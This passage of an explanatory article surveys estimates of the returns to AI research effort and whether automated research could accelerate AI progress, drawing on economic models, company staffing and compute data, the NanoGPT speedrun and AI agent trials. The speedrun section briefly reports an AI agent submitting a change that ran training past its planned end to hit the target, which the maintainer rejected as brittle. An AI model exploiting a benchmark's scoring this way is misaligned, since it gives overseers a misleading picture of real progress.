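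Spillovers also affect what an estimate can predict. If language researchers had doubled their effort while all other fields carried on as before, ideas from computer vision would have arrived no faster, so efficiency would have risen less than the estimated r implies. If AI systems expanded research in every field at once, each field would also have more ideas to borrow from the others. The AI fields grew together during the period the historical estimates cover, so the estimates are a better guide to a broad expansion of research than to an expansion in one field.

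### Research that no paper records

Much of the work on language models takes place in companies that publish only part of it. Ho and Whitfill give this as one reason to doubt their own count, since many people in AI research train models and the number of papers does not measure their work. Unpublished work has probably grown faster than published work, because the leading companies have expanded quickly and several have become more secretive as their methods have become more commercially valuable. This would make the estimate of r too high.

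Efficiency is tripling each year, so total effort would also have to triple each year to bring r down to one. OpenAI's staff has grown more slowly, at about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, though its spending on computing has grown faster.

Some of the missing effort is not research in the usual sense. Epoch AI's article suggests that better data, more than better algorithms, accounts for most of the recent gains. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and buy exercises for models to practise on. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. The people who write and check this material rarely publish papers about it. If the number of these workers grew faster than the number of papers, r is lower than the published estimate for this reason too.

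Academic papers may count for too much. Ho and Whitfill mention the possibility that ideas from outside the big companies tend to be less useful, because an idea that works in a university's small experiments may fail in a training run thousands of times as large. A paper with no effect on any leading model still adds one to the count, but as with the bus-route papers in linear programming, such papers matter for r only if their share has changed.

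Language models have begun to distort publication counts. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large collections of preprints (papers posted before journal review) and found that scientists who use language models produce manuscripts faster. The number of papers can therefore rise without any increase in research. If faster writing added 10% a year to each researcher's output, 58% annual growth in papers would represent only about 49% annual growth in effort, and an r of 1.9 would become 2.3.

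This problem largely doesn't affect the published estimate for language models, because its efficiency data end in 2023, but it would affect an update with newer data. Counting authors is less vulnerable to it, since someone who writes four papers a year instead of two still counts once. However, Ho and Whitfill chose to count papers so that researchers who get more done count for more, and counting authors would lose that advantage.

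## AI companies: effort measured as staff and computing power

OpenAI's research budget in 2024 included about $1 billion for research compute, the computing power used to run experiments, and $700 million for salaries. Counts of papers or authors leave out this compute. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate for language models, in which research effort combines a company's staff with its research compute.

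### Weights from spending

Let L be research labour, K research compute, and w the share of research spending that goes on compute. The growth of effort is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs, and the growth-rate ratio becomes

r = g_A / (w × g_K + (1 − w) × g_L)

The right weight for each input is its elasticity, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. Nobody can observe this directly, but a company's spending can be used to estimate it. A company would gain by moving money to whichever input adds more effort per extra dollar, until both add the same amount. Suppose that at that point it spends $67 on compute for every $33 on researchers. Then 1% more compute costs 67 cents and 1% more researchers cost 33 cents, so the extra compute adds about twice as much effort. If 1% more of both adds exactly 1% to effort, the elasticities must be 0.67 and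 0.33, the same as the spending shares.

Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. They assume that effort rises in proportion when all inputs rise together, which is harmless because λ absorbs any departure from proportionality.

The argument requires companies to be free to adjust their spending on each input. A company that cannot find enough good researchers at the going wage spends too little on labour, so labour's elasticity is higher than its share. A company that has bought chips for future customers may use them in the meantime for low-value experiments, which makes compute's share too high. Cunningham and colleagues note that in such cases the shares still reflect what the company believes about the value of each input.

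### OpenAI since 2022

Ho and Whitfill applied the formula to OpenAI from November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, to 2025. The growth rates use continuous compounding.

- Efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, the usual threefold estimate for language models.
- OpenAI's research compute grew by 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold.
- Its staff grew by 0.85 a year, or 2.3-fold.
- The weight on compute is 0.67. The raw budget gives 59%. Counting only research staff, including their pay in shares and using a broader definition of research spending gives about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill took the middle.

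growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The weight on compute hardly affects this result, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. With a weight of 59%, r is 0.99, and with 75% it is 0.93. Even counting only staff gives 1.29, and counting only compute gives 0.85.

The efficiency figure matters far more. Epoch AI's current best guess, a tenfold gain per year, would make r 2.0. That rate suits this calculation better than the one based on the count of papers, because it covers roughly the same years as the figures for OpenAI's staff and budget.

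Two other problems affect the estimate of r in opposite directions. The compute figure comes from OpenAI's annual spending, and a dollar buys more computing each year. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, a rate that Tadepalli cites, the quantity of computing grew by a factor of about 1.56 a year and r drops to 0.83. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, whose work the calculation omits. Ho and Whitfill expect that staff and computing grew more slowly in universities, so including them would raise r. Tadepalli cites growth of only about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the whole sector. Using that figure instead of OpenAI's staff growth, and changing nothing else, raises r to 1.17.

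### When only labour grows

The 0.96 describes a company whose staff and compute both expand. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed and only the labour grows, as AI systems take over the research. To see what r means in that case, one has to assume how the two inputs combine. Ho and Whitfill use a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard starting point in economics:

E = K^w × L^(1−w)

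Under this function, each input's elasticity stays constant regardless of how much there is of the other. Adding labour always increases research effort, but by less each time if compute does not grow too. If w is two thirds, a company needs eight times as many researchers to double its research effort with the same compute.

Now let AI systems supply the labour, so that L rises in proportion to efficiency while K stays put. Effort then rises only as A^(1/3), and the Jones law becomes

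growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/3 − β)

Progress accelerates if λ/3 is larger than β, or equivalently if r/3 is larger than one. For OpenAI, r/3 is 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last, by 22% if λ is 0.4, as in chess, and by 63% if λ is one.

The weight on compute made little difference to r, but it makes a large difference here. The corrected figure is 0.40 with a weight of 59% and 0.23 with a weight of 75%. A tenfold gain in efficiency a year gives 0.67. To bring the corrected figure above one, efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year, a rate near the top of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50.

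Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to their estimates from publications, and all the central values fall below one. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its range, at 1.07, is still above one.

### Two calculations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues divide compute into two inputs, one for experiments and one for running the AI systems that help with research, for instance by writing code. They calculate the growth of effort as the average growth of these two inputs and staff, weighted by spending. They assume that staff and experimental compute each triple every year, based on estimates that staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. When every input grows at the same rate, the weights don't affect the average, so they get an r of one without knowing how companies divide their budgets.

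They found no data on what companies spend running AI systems for research, and assumed that it was still a small part of the total, but that part may grow. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If this work made up an average of 5% of research spending over that period, it would have added about 0.23 (0.05 × ln 100) to half a year's growth in effort, compared with about 0.52 from everything else. Dividing the same growth in efficiency by this larger total would give an r of 0.73. But the growth-rate ratio is unreliable when effort surges this suddenly, because effort takes years to have its full effect.

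Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the growth of research effort without counting inputs: subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. However, no existing price index fits AI research, where computing gets cheaper every year while researchers' pay does not fall.

Tadepalli objects that the Jones law, because it adds up research effort into a single quantity, implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and calculates two kinds of returns.

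Efficiency returns concern how much work a given stock of chips does on tasks that AI can already perform, and they are the closest to r as the other estimates define it. Tadepalli's weighted average of efficiency growth is 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing this by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year, gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability returns concern the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Tasks that only people can do put a limit on research, however many AI systems are available, and capability returns compare how fast this limit rises with how fast effort grows. The calculation has several steps:

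- Since 2023, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, measured in human working time, has doubled every 131 days. That is a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
- Better software accounts for an estimated 46% of this growth, and larger training runs for the rest.
- Each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do until then. The human share of the work therefore shrinks by 1.16 a year because of software.
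- The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so removing some of the human ones relieves a bottleneck. In the model, the limit on research rises about 2.6 times as fast as the human share shrinks, or by 2.97 a year.
- Dividing by 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60% figure is the least certain step. It depends on how much research work consists of very long tasks, and Tadepalli estimates this from the 15 tasks in a test collection that each took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the estimated capability returns to about 1.4.

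Progress accelerates in this model only if both returns are above one, so the lower one matters most. The inputs and results compare as follows:

| | Ho and Whitfill | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli, efficiency | Tadepalli, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of what research improves | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 2.97 |
| Growth of staff | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Growth of experimental compute | 1.3 | 1.1 | left out | left out |
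| Weight on compute | 0.67 | any | none | none |
| Growth of effort | 1.15 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Returns | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 3.45 |

The three efficiency results are close together, but they are far from independent, because all of them rely at least in part on the threefold estimate of efficiency growth and they use overlapping data about staff. The estimate of 1.07 is above one only because its measure of effort leaves out compute. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's effort figure of 1.15 instead would give 0.80. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the upper end of the range for effort, because compute in Tadepalli's model is used to run AI researchers, whose experiments need no compute. Tadepalli acknowledges that compute for experiments is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

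### Whether labour can replace research compute

The correction by a factor of three depends on the Cobb-Douglas function, which is one of many possible functions. These functions differ in their elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is one, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, a company uses twice as much compute per researcher and the spending shares stay the same. If σ is two, it uses four times as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is zero, it keeps the same amount of compute per researcher and spends a smaller share of its budget on it. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

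With hardware fixed, whether progress can accelerate depends heavily on σ. If σ is above one, abundant AI labour can make up for the missing compute, and progress accelerates if r is above one. If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour is added. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case a constant number of human researchers would already produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

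Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of researcher wages to the price of compute, allowing each company its own average level. The slope, which is their estimate of σ, was 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

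An experiment of a given size may become less informative about the largest models as those models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu re-estimated σ, replacing research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The new estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labour and experiments would be perfect complements, and adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

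The two results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of the same size as a training run became more expensive despite the cheaper chips. Measured by the price of such an experiment, companies were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which would be expected if labour could not replace it.

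Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, research compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

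The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the last column. But when compute prices are calculated the other way, the first σ falls below one, so labour and compute become weak complements. For the period from 2020 on, the standard error of 0.67 is too large to tell whether they are substitutes or complements.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. Their two estimates of σ would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it shifted over the decade. The definition of research compute is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments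 and only 10% to final training runs.

The fixed ratio weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of large experiments the same every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, as a control and, divided by three, in the quantity being explained. This is part of why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation, so the close fit is little reason to trust the estimate.

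Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The best test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

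Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated researchers could get much more out of the same chips by testing ideas in smaller experiments and extrapolating, stopping unpromising runs early, making the code faster, and thinking harder about which ideas to test. Most estimates of σ come from industries like manufacturing, which have no equivalent of a smaller experiment, and they mostly describe changes within about a year. Over longer periods, companies reorganize to make better use of whatever is plentiful, and fast AI systems might do so within weeks.

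More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and so does effort. The threshold for r is then one again, whatever the value of σ. On the OpenAI figures, the number to compare with that threshold would be 0.96 instead of 0.32. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, it would be 2.0 instead of 0.67.

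This works only for experiments on models of a fixed capability. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, better algorithms raise the effective size of both, and the number of large experiments a company can run stays the same. A company could avoid this by pausing the training of more capable models and spending the savings on research.

The dispute is largely about whether researchers need experiments near the scale of the leading models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. One piece of evidence against this need is that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. Forethought also argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run far fewer large experiments than ten years before, yet progress did not slow down.

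That argument has two weaknesses. The number of large experiments each leading company could run matters more than the world's supply of computing power, and a company that raised its research budget along with its training budget would still have been able to run as many as before. Larger training runs also contributed to measured progress, so progress could have stayed fast even if a shortage of experiments was slowing researchers down.

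The evidence that researchers need large experiments comes mostly from people who train the models. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Epoch AI adds that some of the most important techniques, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers, would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2 (2019). Researchers could have had that idea earlier, but they would have needed a larger model to show that it worked.

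Even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling may be high enough to allow a large acceleration first. Forethought calculates it with a function that has a constant σ, and assumes that labour and compute currently matter equally. OpenAI's budget suggests a weight of about two thirds for compute, which lowers the ceiling considerably:

| σ | Highest possible speed, equal weights | Highest possible speed, 0.67 on compute |
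|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 55 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

After talking to AI researchers, Forethought concluded that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible and that one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. It therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from other industries. With two thirds of the weight on compute, a ceiling of at least 30 requires σ to be about 0.9 or more. These are judgements about what unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could do, and no company has been able to test them.

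### Why counting only people makes r too high

Estimates that count only people are biased upwards when computing power is growing, for two reasons. The first is that compute is a research input and has grown faster than staff. Leaving it out understates the growth of effort and credits researchers with gains that came partly from more experiments. For OpenAI, counting only staff gives an estimate of 1.29 instead of 0.96. The bias may be larger for estimates based on publications. The number of language papers grew by about 0.58 a year. If research compute grew as fast as at OpenAI and deserves the same weight, total effort grew by 1.06 a year, and r for language models is about 1.0 instead of 1.9. The bias would be downwards only in a field where compute grew more slowly than the number of researchers.

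The second reason is that the efficiency figures depend on the size of the training run, because some new methods save a larger proportion of computing in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the Transformer needed about 6 times less computing than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. A company that did no research but trained larger Transformers each year would therefore appear to become more efficient.

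Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T also grows. A researcher who watched A and T rise together for a decade would see steady returns to better algorithms, and would not know that those returns would end once T stopped growing.

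The share of measured progress that depended on scale in this way is uncertain. According to Tadepalli's breakdown of the same experiments, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit varies with scale. Counting only that factor would give an r of about 0.1, but it would wrongly exclude the Transformer, which people had to invent before anyone could scale it up. The experiments also stopped at 10^18 operations, so the results for leading models are extrapolated over another five orders of magnitude.

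Epoch AI concludes that existing estimates of r are too high for this reason, but doubts that the effect is strong enough to rule out a software intelligence explosion. The effect may matter less for progress from better training data. In the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 article, models improved considerably without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on larger runs.

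## Effort measured in working hours and controlled runs

Counts of papers, staff and chips are proxies for the time researchers spend thinking. Estimates of the working hours themselves exist for one small piece of AI research, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun.

Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it predicts a sample of web text to a fixed level of accuracy, and the fastest time wins. The model starts from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each record builds on the code of the one before, and its date, code and discussion are public. From May 2024 to April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes, a 33-fold speedup. The hardware stayed the same, so the speedup came from software.

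Most of the gains are small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements that each saved between half a second and four seconds. A few ideas have spread beyond the contest. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it for the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### About 16 hours for each 1%

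In July 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much work a further 1% speedup takes. It focused on records 19 to 82, set since January 2025, because most earlier ones applied known techniques. The later records together cut training time by 57%, and none contributed more than 8%.

METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them, and asked how long six of those had taken:

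| Record | Speedup | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

For the full set of records, METR had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each record's code changes and discussion and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. They were too low for the six records in the table, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58, which gives 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

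The correction has a 95% range of 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to 11 to 26 hours per 1%. It adjusts only the average, so estimates for individual records can still be wrong. One contributor spent 40 hours on record 46, much of it reading and experimenting, while the judge's estimate was about 7 hours. METR calls the judge's estimates "very speculative" and says the true effort could be much higher or lower.

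### Why a steady cost gives no value for r

Each 1% improvement took about the same amount of work while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, and the two contributors had the same impression. METR had expected improvements to take more work as the easy ideas ran out.

In the Jones law with λ equal to one, the hours needed for a 1% gain are proportional to A^β. Efficiency doubled and the hours did not change, so 2^β is about one and β is about zero. Efficiency then grows exponentially with the number of hours worked, H:

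A(H) = A(0) × e^(H/1600)

Every 1,100 hours of work doubles the software's efficiency, however efficient it already is. This means β is zero, so the returns to research effort, λ/β, have no finite value.

Defining r by total effort does not make it constant. METR estimates that all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, of which roughly 330 came before record 19. From then on, total hours rose fivefold and efficiency rose 2.3-fold, or about half a doubling of efficiency for each doubling of hours. If each 1% improvement kept taking 16 hours, the next doubling of total hours would bring 1.5 doublings of efficiency, and the one after that 3. The ratio would keep rising because each doubling of total hours adds more hours than the last, while each doubling of efficiency would take the same number.

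Taken at face value, a β of zero would put the speedrun far above the threshold of one, but the steady cost has several other possible explanations.

### A short window and borrowed ideas

The simplest explanation is that efficiency rose too little to reveal a trend. If β were 0.48, as in computer chess, the hours per 1% would have risen by only 50% between record 19 and record 82. The six records in the table differ by a factor of 14. If all 64 records vary that much, the standard error of β is about 0.5, and even a β of one, which would make r one, is just about compatible with the data. METR also doubts that the hours per 1% would stay constant over a wider range.

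Including data from the start of the contest widens the range but distorts the measure of effort. METR puts the cost before record 19 at around $200 per 1%, less than a tenth of the later figure. Comparing the two periods gives a β of about 1.4 and an r of about 0.7. But the early contributors were mostly applying techniques that other people had developed, and their hours don't include the work of developing them.

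Later contributors also borrowed ideas. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20 contained an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The other two-thirds of the later records imported or adapted existing ideas. If outside research supplied more ideas each year, contributors could have kept finding improvements with the same effort even as the problem got harder.

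The evidence on how much work borrowing ideas saves is inconsistent. By the AI judge's estimates, invented ideas took about eight times as many hours per 1% as imported ones. However, METR told the judge to expect more exploration behind inventions, so the gap is partly a result of the instructions. In the interviews, the three records inspired by outside papers took 17 hours per 1%, and the other three took 13. METR also told the judge that later code takes longer to understand and change, but the judge's estimates still showed no upward trend. This slightly strengthens the finding that the hours needed per 1% stayed steady.

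### Better tools and uncounted work

Better tools may have offset the growing difficulty. Both contributors told METR that their own tools and intuitions had improved while the remaining ideas became harder to find. Faster training also makes experiments quicker to run, and this part of the effect would also occur in a software intelligence explosion.

Records credited to AI agents explain little of it. Four of the first 77 records are credited to an AI agent, each jointly with a person. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, reports speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them. AI coding assistants may have saved contributors time on other records, but METR's estimates do not separate out this effect.

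The hours are also incomplete. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The hours for the six records include such time, but not the roughly 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on general thinking and discussion over the year. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 for the six in the table. People who tried and never set a record are not counted, although METR notes that ten contributors account for 90% of the total speedup.

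As with counts of authors, leaving out some hours hides diminishing returns only if the uncounted share grew. For β to be 0.5, the true hours per 1% improvement must have risen by about half in 15 months, which is possible if the contest attracted more people whose attempts failed.

Even an accurate β for the speedrun might not apply to large models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the speedrun to measure how much less computing it now takes to train a small model to a fixed standard. METR reports that, in this analysis and a similar one by Parker Whitfill, the computing needed for a GPT-2-level model has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. Dividing the natural log of this factor by 0.58, the continuously compounded annual growth rate of language papers, gives an r between 0.8 and 0.9, less than half the published estimate for language models.

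### AI agents with budgets of about $10,000

METR also had six AI models each try to improve the code of record 78. A run could last five days and cost up to about $10,000, including the use of 32 H100 chips. METR compared the results with human work by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same speedup. The AI system is better value only below that budget.

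Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Two other models had positive horizons, the lower of which was $600. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no improvement.

The agents typically found their best improvements early and then slowed down. The newer models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending added only a roughly constant amount. Human contributors got about the same gain from each additional hour. An estimate of r that totaled human and AI work in dollars would therefore combine two kinds of effort with very different returns.

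The agents' raw scores overstated their progress because training times vary randomly. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the code, and keeping the fastest of so many attempts selects lucky runs as well as real improvements. When METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

Some real gains were of little use. For instance, one of Opus 4.8's changes kept training going past its planned end and stopped it as soon as the model reached the target. The contest's maintainer rejected this change as brittle, but would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

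The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, and $14,400 if the same speedup cost them $10,000. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

A larger test had a similar outcome. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents on another version of the contest, scored by the number of training steps. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing alone would have cost $35,000.

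### More thinking on the same hardware

Newer models have done better on different problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. They wrote eight new AI research tasks and gave each system up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Each system designed the experiments, and a separate AI coder, the same in every run, carried them out. Human experts worked under the same conditions.

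The main measure is how much less computing a system needs than the best expert to reach the same result. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted costs, it consistently outperformed people for less money, so it has no expenditure horizon there. But these tasks were new, while speedrun contributors had already spent nearly two years using up the easier ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 final AI submissions they examined.

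The researchers also varied how much one model, Opus 5.0, thought before acting. In the most demanding of four settings, it had to write at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) between experiments, unless the running experiment finished first. At this setting, it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its normal maximum setting, with a 95% range from 0.86 to 2.18, and the total cost was 53% higher. The range includes one, so the extra thinking may have had no effect on efficiency, although efficiency rose across the four settings.

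Extra thinking cost more than it saved at this scale. Jaffe and Sherburn's cost figures imply that it added roughly $140 per run, whereas 38% more time on the chip would have cost about $38. The comparison would be very different for an experiment on thousands of chips, where the same amount of thinking could save far more computing.

The figure of 1.38 describes a single researcher who thinks for longer about each experiment, so it is not an estimate of r. Additional researchers work in parallel, bring different ideas and sometimes duplicate each other's work. The returns to research effort also depend on how much harder a problem becomes after years of progress, which a 40-hour run cannot show.

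TasteVal provides more evidence on whether thinking can replace research compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the computing budget from 40 hours to as little as 10, Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. So better judgement was worth about the same proportion of computing at each budget, at least within this narrow range.

### Experiments that could separate the inputs

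Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical data, and that experiments would be more useful. One of their proposals is to randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve the software. This would measure the elasticity of research output with respect to compute. Estimating that elasticity from spending shares works only if companies divide their budgets well. Random assignment matters because in ordinary data a team may receive more compute as a reward for success.

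Randomly varying the number of researchers as well would show how easily labour replaces compute. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers to that question from two versions of their model. Comparing teams of different sizes, with the same compute per researcher, would also help measure λ.

β is harder to measure, because efficiency has to rise a great deal before its effect shows. The speedrun offers a shortcut. METR suggests starting AI agents from a chosen point in the contest's history. Agents with equal budgets could start from early and late records, and the difference in their progress would show how much harder the problem had become. The obstacle is that models may remember the later records from their training data. When METR started agents from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and METR did not use those runs as evidence.

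Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments of this kind. Two changes account for 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, and both save more computing as runs get larger. The first replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and the second improved the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

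Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of the progress comes from better data. Epoch AI suspects that most of it does. Researchers could train an old and a new design on both old and new data to see how much each change contributes. If data turned out to matter most, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

The main objection to these methods is their cost. Ho and Whitfill concede that testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading AI model, which few organizations can afford. They also warn that researchers might still interpret good experimental data with a flawed model.

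Cunningham and colleagues suggest making randomized experiments cheaper by replacing human labour with AI labour. The speedrun results show a drawback. Experiments using agents whose progress levels off early would underestimate the value of extra human labour. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside AI companies as future work.

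## Errors that the published ranges leave out

A 90% range for r contains the true value with 90% probability only if the model and the figures for effort and efficiency are correct. Erdil and colleagues state this condition for their own Bayesian results. Systematic errors in the figures can produce a narrow range that is wrong. Chan and colleagues take the estimates for AI fields as evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but note that this finding relies on limited data and stylized assumptions.

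Omitting a source of error makes a published range too narrow. The range for computer vision, 0.82 to 2.42, implies a roughly 15% chance that r is below one. Suppose that a further error typically makes the estimate too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The range then widens to about 0.6 to 3.3, and the chance that r is below one rises to about 25%. Errors from the choice of prior or from unmeasured growth in computing power can be this large, as can the errors described below, several of which bias the estimate mainly in one direction.

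### Effort that follows progress

People join a field because it looks promising, and companies expand teams that get results, so research effort is partly caused by progress. Economists call this problem endogeneity.

In an extreme case, the growth-rate ratio contains no information about r. Suppose that every 1% gain in efficiency attracts 0.7% more researchers (an invented figure). Effort then grows 0.7 times as fast as efficiency, so the ratio is 1.4 whatever the true r is. The ratio reflects only how strongly efficiency gains attract researchers. The true r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, r is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 14%. A single average over the whole period hides that slowdown.

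Even a detailed record like the one for chess, which shows the slowdown, can give biased estimates if developers adjust their effort to how easy progress is. If they submit more tests when they can see easy improvements ahead, the extra tests coincide with gains that would have been easy anyway, and the estimates of λ and r are too high. If they try harder when they are stuck, the estimates are too low. With β unchanged, the chess estimate of r would rise to one if the true λ were 0.48 instead of 0.39, which is not a large correction.

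It is also hard outside chess to find an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research effort. For example, a cut in public research grants, made for reasons unrelated to AI, would reduce the number of academics working on AI. But the same grants pay for computers, so the cut could also slow progress by reducing researchers' computing power.

Erdil and colleagues found no suitable instrumental variable for chess. Even a good one would probably have raised the standard error above 0.15, because instruments usually reduce bias but add noise.

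### Whom to count

In a young field, a narrow count of effort grows faster than a broad one and therefore gives a lower r.

In an example with invented numbers, a field's efficiency rises 32-fold, or five doublings, in ten years. Over the same period, the number of specialists in the field grows from 50 to 3,200, and the wider research community they belong to grows from 10,000 to 40,000.

| Who counts as effort | At the start | After ten years | Growth | r |
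|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 50 | 3,200 | 64-fold | 0.8 |
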